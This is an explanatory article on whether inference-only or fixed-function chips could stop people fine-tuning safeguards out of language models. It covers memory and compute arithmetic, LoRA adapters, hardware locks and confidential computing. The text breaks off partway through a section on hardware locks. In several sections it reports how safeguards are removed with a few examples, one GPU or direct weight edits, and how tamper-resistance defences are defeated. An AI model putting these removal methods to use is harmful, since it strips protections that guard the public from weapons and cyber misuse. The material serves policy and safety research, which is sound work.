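# Could inference-only or fixed-function chips stop people fine-tuning the safeguards out of AI models?

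## What running a model and fine-tuning it each ask of a chip

A large language model is a computer program whose behaviour depends almost entirely on a long list of numbers, usually billions of them, called weights. The program itself is fairly short and much the same from one model to the next, so models differ mainly in their weights, which training sets. Once training ends, the developer can copy the weights to other machines and run the model there. Running a finished model, which means giving it text and getting text back, is called inference. Inference reads the weights but doesn't change them.

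Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a small amount of data to change how it behaves. A company might fine-tune a model to write in its house style or handle its technical vocabulary. Developers also train their models to refuse some requests, such as those for help building weapons, and these refusals are the main safeguards at issue here. They are stored in the same weights as everything else the model has learned, so anyone who can alter the weights can alter the refusals. Published experiments show that quite small fine-tunes can remove the refusals.

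Most AI work runs on graphics processors (GPUs), which can both train and run models. Some newer chips do little besides running models (inference), and a few have one model's weights built permanently into the circuit. If powerful models ran only on chips like these, fine-tuning the safeguards away might become harder. How much harder depends on what fine-tuning needs from a chip that inference doesn't.

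### One training step

A model turns each token, which is a word or piece of a word, into a list of numbers and passes that list through a stack of layers. Most of the work in a layer is matrix multiplication, in which the chip multiplies an input list x by a grid of weights W to get an output list y = Wx.

Training starts with this same calculation, the forward pass, except that the chip keeps the intermediate results from every layer (the activations) because it will need them again. The model then assigns a probability to each possible next token. The training program compares these probabilities with the token that came next in the training text and computes the loss, a single number that is high when the model gave the right token a low probability.

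The backward pass then calculates each weight's gradient, which is how the loss would change if that weight changed slightly. *LoRA Without Regret*, a 2025 article from the AI company Thinking Machines, sets out the operations for one matrix, W. The chip already has the gradient for the layer's output. It multiplies this by W, flipped on its diagonal, to get the gradient for the layer's input, which it passes to the previous layer. It also multiplies the output gradient by the stored input x to get the gradient for W. Finally, an optimiser uses the gradients to move every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. The usual optimiser, Adam, keeps two running averages for each weight, one of its gradient and one of the gradient squared, and uses them to set the size of each move. The cycle then repeats with new text.

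Fine-tuning and inference differ more in what a chip has to store and write than in the arithmetic. The backward pass used in fine-tuning, like the forward pass, is mostly matrix multiplication, which inference chips do well. But inference never requires a chip to keep activations for a backward pass, store a gradient for every weight, or overwrite the weights.

### Memory

A model with 8 billion weights, which is small by current standards, needs 16 GB of memory to hold them at 16-bit precision, because each weight takes two bytes. Inference needs little more than that. The research group EleutherAI put the overhead at 20% or less in a 2023 guide, which would bring the total to at most about 19 GB.

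Long inputs increase the memory needed to run a model, because the model keeps a cache of results for the tokens it has already read, and the cache grows with every token. *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, a chapter written at Google DeepMind for the textbook *How To Scale Your Model*, calculates that this cache takes up 8 GB for about 8,000 tokens on what it calls a moderately sized model. So in practice, even a chip with permanently fixed weights needs some writable memory.

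Full fine-tuning, in which every weight can move, asks for far more. The standard count comes from Rajbhandari, Rasley and colleagues (2019), in *ZeRO*, a Microsoft paper on fitting large models into limited memory. It assumes Adam and a mix of 16-bit and 32-bit numbers:

| What the memory holds | Bytes per weight | For 8 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| Weights, 16-bit | 2 | 16 GB |
| Gradients, 16-bit | 2 | 16 GB |
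| Second copy of the weights, 32-bit | 4 | 32 GB |
| Running average of the gradient | 4 | 32 GB |
| Running average of the gradient squared | 4 | 32 GB |
| Total | 16 | 128 GB |

The second copy of the weights is needed because a single step changes most weights by so little that 16-bit rounding could lose the change. Researchers still use the same 16-byte convention, for instance in *Placement Semantics for Distributed Deep Learning* (2026).

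Activations take up memory beyond the 128 GB, and their size depends on how much text the chip processes at once. In an example from Rajbhandari and colleagues, a model of only 1.5 billion weights needed about 60 GB for activations, compared with 24 GB for everything in the table. A common way to reduce this is to discard most activations and recompute them during the backward pass. In the example, that cut the 60 GB to about 8 GB but added roughly a third more computation.

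These figures describe ordinary practice, not minimums. EleutherAI lists optimisers that would cut the 16 bytes per weight to 12 or 10. At 10 bytes, the 8-billion-weight model would need 80 GB. *ZeRO* was designed to divide the memory load among many chips. A model of a trillion weights needs about 16 TB at 16 bytes per weight, which is 16 GB on each of 1,024 GPUs. A chip with little memory therefore makes full fine-tuning slower and requires more chips, but doesn't prevent it if the chips can exchange data quickly enough.

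### Computation

During inference, each weight takes part in about two operations per token, one multiplication and one addition, according to *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026). A model with 8 billion weights therefore needs about 16 billion operations per token. Training takes three times as many, because the backward pass does two multiplications for each one in the forward pass. This rule of six operations per weight per token goes back at least to *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), an OpenAI paper. The rule leaves out attention, in which tokens are matched against one another, but *How To Scale Your Model* estimates that attention dominates the computation in training only when texts reach tens of thousands of tokens.

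Suppose someone fine-tunes this model on ten million tokens, roughly eighty novels' worth of text. This takes 6 × 8 billion × 10 million, or 4.8 × 10¹⁷, operations, far fewer than training the largest models takes. By about mid-2025, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing trends, had identified 33 models trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, some 20 million times more than the fine-tune. It estimates that GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations and that the largest training run it lists, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶, a billion times the fine-tune.

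By EleutherAI's rule of thumb, Nvidia's A100, a data-centre GPU from 2020, performs about 120 trillion useful operations a second in training. At that rate, the fine-tune would take a little over an hour of A100 time, though it needs 128 GB of memory and so would have to be split across two 80 GB chips. A run of 10²⁵ operations would take one A100 about 2,600 years.

The gap is still enormous when we compare fine-tuning and training for the same model, rather than a small model's fine-tune with a large model's training. The model's size then cancels out, and only the number of tokens matters. Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta (one whose weights anyone can download), took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations to train, according to Epoch AI. Fine-tuning it on the same ten million tokens would take about 2.4 × 10¹⁹ operations, or one 1.6-millionth of the training total.

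Training takes three times as many operations per token as inference, so our ten-million-token fine-tune uses as many operations as running the same model over thirty million tokens. A busy server routinely processes that many tokens. A limit on total operations low enough to stop the fine-tune would therefore stop a good deal of normal use as well.

Limits of that kind are also getting harder to set for frontier models. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) states that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took no more than 10²⁶ operations to train. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) called this "really bad news" for agreements that rely on verifying computation. Fine-tuning has always taken too little computation to reach such thresholds.

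### Adapters

Fine-tuning doesn't have to change every weight, although the arithmetic so far has assumed that it does. In *LoRA*, Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) proposed freezing the original weights and training a small set of extra numbers, called an adapter, alongside them. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, is now the usual kind of adapter.

LoRA replaces a weight matrix W with W + BA. B is tall and narrow and A is short and wide, so BA has the same shape as W, but B and A together contain far fewer numbers. Their shared inner dimension, r, is the rank. B starts as all zeros, so the adapter has no effect until training changes B.

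Suppose W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns. Full fine-tuning would adjust all 16,777,216 of its entries. With a rank of 8, B has 4,096 × 8 entries and A has 8 × 4,096, so the adapter has 65,536 trainable numbers, one for every 256 in W. In general, the count falls from d_in × d_out to r × (d_in + d_out), where d_in and d_out are the input and output widths and r is the rank (*Bayesian-LoRA*, 2026). These sizes are realistic; *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) gives the same width and rank as its examples.

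LoRA removes most of the memory needed for full fine-tuning, because only the adapter needs gradients, running averages and 32-bit copies. According to Thinking Machines, the smallest possible adapter for Llama 3.1 8B has 3 million trainable numbers, and a very large one has 700 million. At 16 bytes each, that adds between 0.05 GB and 11 GB to the 16 GB of frozen weights, before counting activations. For GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, Hu and colleagues report that training memory fell from 1.2 TB to 350 GB, and 350 GB is the size of the model at 16 bits. Thinking Machines say that full fine-tuning generally takes about ten times as many chips as running the model, while LoRA takes only slightly more.

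Computation falls less, to about two-thirds, because the chip skips only the calculation of a gradient for W. It still has to do the forward pass and send gradients back through the frozen layers to reach the adapters in earlier ones.

In Thinking Machines' experiments, LoRA adapters performed as well as full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized datasets, but fell behind once a dataset held more information than the adapter could store. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues, 2025) found that the two methods leave the weight matrices with very different internal structure, so equal scores don't show that the resulting models are equivalent. But fine-tuning to remove refusals typically involves little data, so it falls in the range where adapters do well.

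Adapters matter for the hardware question mainly because training one never writes to the original weights, W. The chip reads W in both the forward and backward passes, and everything that changes fits in a small separate space. A chip with permanently fixed weights could therefore train an adapter in principle, if it can also run the backward pass and has enough writable memory.

Using an adapter is easier still. Whoever trained it can merge BA into W, or leave W alone and have the chip compute Wx and B(Ax) separately and add the results. In the second case, the adapter stays a small separate file. One of Hu and colleagues' GPT-3 adapters takes up 35 MB, compared with 350 GB for the model. Someone could train an adapter on an ordinary GPU and later load it onto a machine that could not have trained it.

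At least one chip design keeps a model's weights fixed while letting its behaviour change. *PRIMAL* (Chong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an inference accelerator, so far only simulated, that writes the weights once into a dense memory that keeps its contents without power. A smaller, fast memory beside it holds adapters, which the chip can swap between tasks so that customers can adapt the model cheaply.

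### Three ways a chip can stand in the way

An **inference-optimised chip** is programmable and loads a model's weights from memory, but it is designed to run models cheaply. Arithmetic speed is not all that matters for this job, and an index that Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists for November 2026 also compares inference hardware on memory and communication between chips. The small AI processors in phones and laptops, often called NPUs, mostly belong in this category too. Inference-optimised chips hinder fine-tuning because they do it badly. They may have too little memory, lack high-precision arithmetic, or come without software for the backward pass. These obstacles add cost and effort, which adapters reduce a good deal.

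A **hardwired chip** has one model's weights built permanently into its circuit, and a few are already commercial products. Nobody can fully fine-tune the model on the chip, because its weights can't be overwritten. Users may still be able to add an adapter if the chip has writable memory for one and its maker lets them load it.

A **use-restricted chip** can train models but has a mechanism that blocks some uses or makes them depend on a licence. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, reviews 20 proposed mechanisms for monitoring, verifying or enforcing how AI hardware is used. One would give each chip a usage allowance that runs down with every authorised computation, and another would halt the chip after a set number of operations. Ansari rates on-chip counting of operations as still requiring research, meaning it is technically plausible but has no working prototype.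 Even a perfect counter would struggle to stop fine-tuning, because fine-tuning takes so few operations. The European Union's AI Act, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and a cap at that level would allow twenty million fine-tunes like the one above before it took effect. To stop safeguard removal, a restriction would have to detect what kind of work the chip was doing.

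Which of these obstacles would make safeguard removal rarer depends on the model and on who is attempting it. A chip can only limit what happens on that chip, so if a model's weights are available for download, a person who wants to remove its safeguards can avoid inference-only hardware and rent a GPU for an hour or two. If the weights have never left the developer's control, that person has to get hold of them first, and the design of the chip might then make a difference. Cost and inconvenience can be enough to stop a hobbyist with one computer but hardly slow a government with its own data centres.

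## How easily fine-tuning removes safeguards

Removing a model's safeguards can take far less training than the ten-million-token fine-tune estimated above. In 2023, Qi and colleagues used as few as ten training examples to break the refusals of Llama-2, an open-weight model from Meta, and GPT-3.5 Turbo, which OpenAI ran on its own servers and let customers fine-tune. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) reports that this cost less than $0.20 through OpenAI's service. *Guardrails Under Test*, a July 2026 article from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, cites another experiment in which an adapter trained on a single graphics card almost eliminated the refusals of a much larger open model.

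Newer models have not done noticeably better. *RefusalGuard* (2026) proposes a defence, but first tests models without one, using adapters trained on ten harmful examples. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) compared 21 open-weight models under nine kinds of tampering, then tried two larger models. They scored each response from 0 to 1, with higher scores for answers that comply with a harmful request specifically and convincingly.

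| Model | What the fine-tune took | Result | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (hosted) | 10 examples, under $0.20 | Safeguards compromised | Gomes |
| An open model with 70 billion weights | One graphics card, under $200 | Refusals fell to about 1% | Combating Terrorism Center |
| Gemma-2-2B | 10 examples | Refusals fell below 30% | *RefusalGuard* |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 10 examples | 72–79% of attacks succeeded | *RefusalGuard* |
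| Qwen3-32B | 64 examples | Harmfulness score of 0.86 | Hossain and colleagues |
| Llama-3-70B | 64 examples | Harmfulness score of 0.93 | Hossain and colleagues |

None of the 21 models in the main comparison resisted every attack. Hossain and colleagues counted an attack only if the altered model kept at least 90% of its score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning. Under this condition, the worst attack on each model still scored above 0.74. The condition is sensible because a model that has lost most of its knowledge isn't much help to anyone planning harm. When they dropped the condition, one fine-tune left Qwen3-8B answering harmful requests but cut its accuracy on the test from 59% to 18%.

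They also found that full fine-tuning averaged 0.82 across the models and adapters averaged 0.81, so an attacker loses almost nothing by using adapters, which need less memory. Larger models were no better protected in the range they tested. With the same kind of adapter attack, the 70-billion-weight Llama scored higher than the 8-billion-weight version (0.93 against 0.83), and the larger Qwen also scored higher than the smaller one. If each of the 64 examples were 1,000 tokens long, one pass over them with the 70-billion-weight model would take about 2.7 × 10¹⁶ operations, or under four minutes on an A100.

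The figures in the table don't all measure the same thing. A model can give a safe answer to a loaded question without refusing it, so a fall in refusals overstates the rise in harm. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) scored the same fine-tuned models on both compliance and harm, and found that they complied more often than they produced anything harmful, though the two measures agreed better for larger models. The models are also small by current standards. Most of those that Hossain and colleagues tested have 8 billion weights or fewer, and they call their work on the two larger ones preliminary. The evidence that fine-tuning can cheaply remove refusals is strong for models of up to 70 billion weights and weaker for larger ones.

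### Harmless data and hosted models

Fine-tuning can weaken refusals even when nobody intends it to. Hossain and colleagues tested fine-tuning on harmless data as one of their nine threats, and found that it made models more harmful with little loss of capability. The effect was much smaller than that of an attack. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the average harmfulness score was 0.35 after harmless fine-tuning and 0.85 after malicious fine-tuning. The 0.35 is closer to a bad case than a typical one, because the researchers tried many training settings and reported the most harmful result.

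How much safety a model loses in fine-tuning seems to depend a good deal on the model. *DataShield* (2026) fine-tuned several models on the same everyday instructions. Llama 3 showed no obvious drop in safety, while Qwen2.5 became severely less safe. Removing the riskiest 20% of the examples helped, but some of the resulting models were still much less safe than the originals. A company that fine-tunes a model for its own use may not notice the damage, because standard evaluations often miss it, according to *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), a report from the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations.

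A chip would have difficulty blocking malicious fine-tuning while allowing the rest, because both are short runs of the same arithmetic. Permitted fine-tuning can also accidentally do some of the same damage to a model's safeguards. A chip that can't fine-tune at all would prevent this accidental damage too, but it would also block every legitimate use of fine-tuning.

Keeping the weights private doesn't remove the problem if the developer sells fine-tuning as a service. The customer uploads training data, the developer trains the model on its chips, and the customer uses the altered model over the internet. Qi and colleagues' attack on GPT-3.5 Turbo worked this way. Gomes cites this attack to argue that restricting the release of weights "addresses one vector" and leaves the underlying weakness in place. According to a comparison of developers by the Future of Life Institute, a US non-profit,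 in late 2025 OpenAI offered fine-tuning for versions of GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, Google offered it for models up to Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Anthropic offered it only for Claude 3 Haiku, an older and smaller model.

Still, Gomes understates what a developer can do when it hosts the fine-tuning. It can inspect the training data, test the altered model before the customer gets it, or close the account. Hossain and colleagues cite work in which attackers got harmful data past such checks, but someone who has downloaded the weights faces no checks. A developer can also stop offering fine-tuning on its strongest models, which requires no new chips.

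### Very large models

The best open-weight models are far larger than the ones in these experiments. The Combating Terrorism Center's article uses the example of a model with 2.8 trillion weights. At 16-bit precision, the weights would take up 5.6 TB, the combined memory of 70 GPUs with 80 GB each. Even training an adapter requires holding all the weights in memory.

For this reason, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, expect the risk from the largest models to come mainly from well-resourced groups. The framework is the work of Concordia AI, a social enterprise concerned with AI safety, and Z.AI, the Chinese company that develops the open-weight GLM models. It divides the people who might misuse an open model into four kinds:

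- ordinary users, who don't change weights and rely on what others have published
- skilled developers, who can train adapters on a single machine
- professional teams, who can manage full fine-tuning
- actors with money, data and expertise comparable to those of an AI developer.

Only the last two have much chance of altering a model of several trillion weights. But a single success is enough, because whoever achieves it can publish the altered weights, which ordinary users can then easily download and run, as Tse and colleagues point out. This already happens with smaller models. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports thousands of open-weight text models that people have fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards. If a model is too big to run at home, somebody could host a copy without safeguards as an online service,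 and users would need only a phone to reach it. The Combating Terrorism Center's article considers such hosting a realistic danger.

The number of people who can fine-tune a model is a poor guide to how many could use the result. Most users need only inference, and any chip that loads model weights from memory can run an altered copy as well as the original.

Some methods alter a model without fine-tuning. They edit the weights directly and need no training data. According to an article from the Combating Terrorism Center, such an edit has worked on Kimi K2, a model with about a trillion weights from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The Center cautions that at this scale the outcome is uncertain and the edited model often performs worse. When the article came out, nobody outside Moonshot knew whether the company's newer Kimi K3 would resist better. A hardware limit on training might not stop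 these edits, because they involve no training run to detect.

Tse and colleagues cite evidence that removing safeguards increases dangerous capabilities more in larger models. The difficulty of altering the largest models is therefore little comfort, because altering them would also do the most harm.

### Making the model itself resist tampering

Inference-only or fixed-function chips would matter much less if safeguards could survive fine-tuning, and researchers have proposed dozens of ways to achieve this. Most modify the finished model so that later training has less effect. Papers introducing these defences often report that the defences withstand hostile fine-tuning on thousands or tens of thousands of examples. Casper and colleagues found that when other researchers attack them, the best last for only several hundred training steps. *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight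 AI systems* (2025), from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), says safeguards can be removed in minutes with dozens of examples.

Hossain and colleagues rebuilt seven such defences and attacked them. Four barely changed the outcome on the two models the team reports in most detail. A fifth, TAR, lowered the average score on Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 0.85 to 0.79 and had no effect on the other two models. The version that TAR's inventors released did somewhat better in the worst case, but it scored about 18% on the knowledge test, compared with 45% for the undefended model.

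The defences looked more useful against a weaker attack that used few training steps and only 2% harmful data. After some tuning, one of them cut the score on Qwen3-8B from 0.56 to 0.07. Such a defence might help a company that runs a fine-tuning service and can cap how much training each customer does, but it won't help once the weights are public, because the attacker can train for longer.

#### Filtering the training data

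A more promising approach is to stop the model from learning dangerous material. Someone who strips its refusals then gets a model that will answer but knows little about that material. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues at EleutherAI, UK AISI and the University of Oxford tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (2026). They trained several models of 6.9 billion weights each from scratch on 550 billion tokens of text. They used unfiltered text for one model, and for the others they first removed documents about biology that could bear on weapons.

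The filter had two stages. A keyword list flagged suspect documents, and a small language model then selected which of them to remove. Filtering used less than 1% as much computation as training. The strictest version skipped the second stage and removed every flagged document, about 8% of the main training text and 9% of a smaller, higher-quality set used at the end of training.

O'Brien and colleagues tested the models with biology questions that stand in for dangerous knowledge without containing it. The filtered models did much worse on these than the unfiltered one and about equally well on everything else. The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing material, but after 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of relevant text, these models still had not caught up with the unfiltered one. According to the paper, this resistance is more than ten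 times that of the best defences that developers apply after training. Casper said in a University of Oxford statement (2025) that the model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after further training attempts".

O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps of fine-tuning is not a very large amount in absolute terms. Fine-tuning a model with 6.9 billion weights on 300 million tokens takes about 1.2 × 10¹⁹ operations, which is 29 hours on one A100 and less than a thousandth of the computation used in the original training. Casper and colleagues estimate that such an attack might cost tens of dollars. O'Brien and colleagues think good training data may be the bottleneck, since their harmless stand-in material and questions cost over $200,000 to produce. They also admit that nobody understands well how much effort a dangerous equivalent would take, or how well it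 would work.

Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using dangerous information that somebody puts in the prompt or that the model finds by searching the web. When O'Brien and colleagues combined supplying such information with fine-tuning, every defence they tried failed. Filtering also limits what a model knows, not its willingness to help. Models trained without toxic or generally harmful text did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than others, probably because complying with a bad request takes no special knowledge. So a filter might keep a model ignorant of virology, but it wouldn't preserve the model's refusal to write a threatening letter after fine-tuning.

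#### What later tests found

*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) both extends the result and casts doubt on it. The researchers removed medical knowledge, instead of weapons-related biology, from models of up to 1.8 billion weights. When they cut individual words and phrases out of the training text, relearning the knowledge took 13 times as many fine-tuning tokens as when they tried to make a finished model forget it. The ratio was only 1.5 when they removed whole documents, as O'Brien and colleagues did. The two studies measure recovery differently, but the gap is a reason not to assume that filtering always gives an advantage of "more than ten times".

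*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) went beyond filtering by also training the model against the unwanted material while it learned everything else. To match an unfiltered model, a billion-weight model trained this way needed over 20 times as many tokens of medical text as one trained with filtering alone.

The most serious challenge comes from *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, 2026), which starts from the fact that many different sets of weights produce exactly the same outputs. Multiplying some weights by a number and dividing others to match, for example, leaves every output unchanged but may make the model learn faster or slower. A filtered model could therefore seem resistant merely because its weights happened to end up in a form that makes it learn slowly.

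Rosati and colleagues tested this on O'Brien and colleagues' models with a short fine-tune of 293 steps. The filtered model reached 58.5% accuracy on the questions it was training on, and the unfiltered model reached 68.9%. After Rosati and colleagues rewrote the filtered model's weights in an equivalent form, which takes no data or training, it reached 69.3%. Rewriting the unfiltered model's weights could also make it learn more slowly than the filtered one, even though the unfiltered model had seen all the dangerous text. Rosati and colleagues conclude that filtering may give little or no tamper resistance.

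Their numbers support a weaker conclusion. On questions held back from training, the rewritten filtered model scored 54%, up from 45% but still below the unfiltered model's 60%. With only three runs per model and a spread of several points between runs, it's hard to say whether the remaining gap is real. Training for 293 steps on test questions also differs from training for 10,000 steps on scientific text, so the longer result still needs a direct retest. The experiment does show that one slow fine-tune is poor evidence that a model will always be slow to fine-tune, and this applies to the 13-fold and 20-fold figures as well.

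Developers have built few of these ideas into the models people use. The Future of Life Institute's comparison covered seven companies that had released weights by late 2025, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and DeepSeek, and listed no tamper-resistant safeguards for any of them. As of March 2026, Casper and colleagues knew of only one frontier open-weight model, OpenAI's gpt-oss, whose developer had reported testing it against hostile fine-tuning before release. OpenAI also tried a form of data filtering on that model and found it ineffective.

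### Misuse by prompting alone

All of this concerns people who change a model's weights or use a copy that someone else has changed. Others ask the unmodified model for help and often get it.

The Combating Terrorism Center's article reports a pilot study by Tech Against Terrorism, an organisation that works against terrorist use of the internet. The study sent harmful requests to 27 models, 23 of them open-weight, and graded nearly 2,500 responses. Each request was a single message that made no attempt to trick the model. About a third of the responses gave real help beyond what a web search would turn up. Only 57% were full refusals, and in another 15% the model opened with a refusal but then supplied the content. Models complied with 17% of requests that stated a harmful aim and with 42% of the same requests when the user claimed to be a researcher.

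Somebody had deliberately stripped the safeguards from two of the 27 models, which complied with 89% and 100% of the requests. The rest complied much less often but were still far from safe. How much an attacker gains by changing the weights also depends on the subject. The models refused around 80% of requests about explosives, so a stripped copy would add a lot there. It would add less for planning, avoiding detection and running operations autonomously, where the models complied with roughly two-thirds of requests. The exact percentages deserve some caution because this was the benchmark's first run, it included only two stripped models, and the organisation that ran it wants more testing of this kind.

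UK AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), found something similar in computer security when they tested Kimi K3 in July 2026, as Moonshot served it before the weights were public. They did not fine-tune the model, but according to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), its safeguards did not stop it from trying to develop exploits, which are programs that take advantage of software flaws, or from attacking a simulated company network. The model got through 17 of the attack's 32 steps on average and completed the attack in one attempt out of ten.

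Changed weights clearly matter in other fields, such as image generation, where Casper and colleagues note that modified open-weight models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. Changed weights probably matter most for requests that models refuse reliably, such as those about biological weapons, where a single success could also be worst. For text models overall, the evidence doesn't allow a ranking by total harm. Tech Against Terrorism has recorded more than 30 real plots or attacks in which AI served as an operational assistant, but the count alone doesn't show how many involved an altered model. The pilot suggests that prompting alone accounts for a substantial share of the help available to would-be attackers, and perhaps most of the help with everyday planning.

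No limit on training can reduce that share, because prompting requires only inference. UK AISI and CAISI would have gotten the same help with exploits from a chip with Kimi K3's original weights permanently built into its circuit.

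## Where the weights are kept, and whether they can be tied to one chip

An inference-only chip can't stop anyone from fine-tuning a copy of the model on a different chip. Weights are a file, and a copy works as well as the original. So a limit built into the deployment chip prevents fine-tuning only if the weights can't leave that chip in readable form.

How easily they can leave depends on how the developer makes the model available.

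| Where the weights are | Who might fine-tune the safeguards away | On whose hardware | What an inference-only chip would change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published for download | Anyone | Their own or rented GPUs | Nothing |
| Developer's servers, no fine-tuning service | An employee or intruder | The developer's | Very little |
| Developer's servers, with a fine-tuning service | A customer | The developer's | Nothing while the service continues |
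| A device or a customer's own servers | The owner | The same machine, or any other they can copy the weights to | A good deal, but only if they can't copy the weights |
| Stolen | The thief, or anyone the thief gives them to | Any GPUs they can get | Nothing, unless the stolen file is unreadable off the chip |

Tse and colleagues note that a developer can release a private model later but can't take back a released one. A hardware limit could restrict the fine-tuning of published models only if nearly every chip able to train them, including those people already own, enforced it through licensing or some other mechanism. Gomes favours checks in the chips so that developers can keep sharing weights widely, but accepts that older hardware is a difficulty. Restricting who can buy GPUs would not fully solve this. Gomes cites a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of export-controlled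 Nvidia GPUs between October 2024 and May 2025.

When a developer hosts the model, users exchange text with it but can't access the weights, whatever chip it runs on. A fine-tuning service does let customers change the model, but the developer runs that service on chips that can train, so serving the model on inference-only chips wouldn't affect it. The developer also needs training hardware to build models, and an employee or intruder with deep enough access could fine-tune the model on that hardware or copy the weights out.

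The deployment chip matters most when the developer hands the model over, inside a phone or on a customer's own servers. A bank might want the model on its own servers so that its data never leaves the building, but the bank then controls the machine. The Future of Life Institute's *Exploration of secure hardware solutions for safe AI deployment* (2023), a project with the start-up Mithril Security, described extracting the weights from an ordinary deployment of this kind as "trivial". An inference-only chip that loads its weights from a normal disk has the same problem, because the owner can copy the disk.

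Any private model can become public if its weights are stolen. Clifford, Saravanan and colleagues, who work on hardware locks, cite the leak of Meta's Llama weights, which Meta had shared only with people who accepted its terms. After a break-in on 6 October 2026, Fireworks AI, a US start-up that hosts models for other companies, told customers that it had found no unauthorised access to their models or datasets. Intruders got in again on 24 October through a cloud supplier, and in November the company confirmed that the intruders had reached some customers' training data and incomplete model weights, as 林 (2026) reported in *警惕AI資安風險*.

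Model weights are especially exposed to theft during inference. *CloakLM* (2026), which proposes disguising weights in GPU memory, describes how developers serve models from many rented machines and data centres, where the same weights stay in place for millions of requests. Putting a powerful model on more inference chips in more locations therefore gives thieves more targets, unless the chips also keep the weights secret.

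### Decrypting the weights only inside the chip

Encryption easily protects weights stored on a disk, but a chip normally has to decrypt them before it can compute with them. Methods exist for computing on encrypted numbers, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) describes them as too immature for AI inference at the necessary speed and scale.

Confidential computing is the practical alternative. The processor decrypts the weights only inside a protected area of memory, which other programs, the operating system and the administrator can't read. A customer can therefore own the server without being able to read the model's weights.

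The developer still has to know that the machine asking for the decryption key really is a protected one running the right program. Attestation provides this evidence. In outline, the designs that Pattern Labs and Anthropic and Nvidia have published work like this:

1. The developer encrypts the weights, sends the encrypted file to the customer, and leaves the key with a separate key service.
2. The customer's machine starts an approved inference program in the protected area. As the program loads, the hardware computes a short code from it, which would come out differently if anyone had altered the program.
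3. The hardware puts this code in a report and signs it. According to Nvidia's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down*, each of its current GPUs signs with a private key that the company fuses into the chip during manufacture and that no software can read. The report also includes a temporary public key from the protected area.
4. The key service checks the signature and compares the code with those of the approved programs. If everything matches, it encrypts the decryption key so that only this protected area can open it, and sends it over.
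5. The program decrypts the weights inside the protected area and starts answering requests.

This check usually happens once, at start-up, so it doesn't slow down individual answers. The check also lets a developer lease a model instead of selling it. The Future of Life Institute's demonstration included an off-switch and a usage meter that the borrower couldn't remove. However, it ran on ordinary Intel processors and was not ready for real use.

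*Protecting CPU AI On Edge TEEs* (2026) describes a similar scheme for small devices. Anyone can copy the encrypted model stored on the device, but the key comes from a secret that only the device's protected area can read. That area runs only programs with an approved signature, so the owner can't load their own program to read or retrain the weights.

### What this does to fine-tuning

Confidential computing doesn't make a chip inference-only. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, trained models of more than 40 billion weights on eight GPUs with the protection switched on, and lost only 10–13% of the speed. The developer prevents fine-tuning by choosing which programs to approve. If the only approved program does inference, the customer can't run a backward pass on the developer's weights, though the same GPU can still train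 any other model.

Keeping the weights secret also makes adapters harder to misuse, because a customer who can't read the weights can't train an adapter on another machine in the usual way.

This makes inference-only chips look redundant at first. If the protected area holds, the customer can't fine-tune the model even on an ordinary GPU. If it fails and the weights get out, the customer can move them to another GPU, where the original chip's limits don't apply.

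Restricting a chip to inference could make the weights easier to keep secret. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a research agenda from RAND, the security company Irregular and others, proposes a "secure weight module" that does little except inference. The weights would be stored in memory that can be written only once. Inputs and outputs would use separate memory, and the fixed connections between the two would include no route out for the weights. Today's protected processors depend on dozens of hardware and software components, and a flaw in any one of them can expose the weights. The module would have no operating system and no general-purpose instructions, so there would be far less to attack. It might be simple enough for engineers to prove mathematically that its main protections hold.

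This design limits the module to inference because a chip with fewer functions has fewer ways to leak, so the ban on training is mostly a by-product.

A developer that hosts its own model can watch for misuse and close accounts, but it loses this ability if it seals the model inside a customer's machine. In Nvidia's design, the developer can't see the prompts or the answers, which protects the customer's privacy. Many harmful requests succeed by prompting alone, so preventing fine-tuning this way could mean giving up a safeguard against a more common problem.

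### Using a chip's own quirks as the key

A developer can also tie weights to hardware by deriving the key from physical features of the chip. In *Locking Machine Learning Models into Hardware* (2024), Clifford, Saravanan and colleagues tried several ways of doing this on small models and divided them into hard and soft locks.

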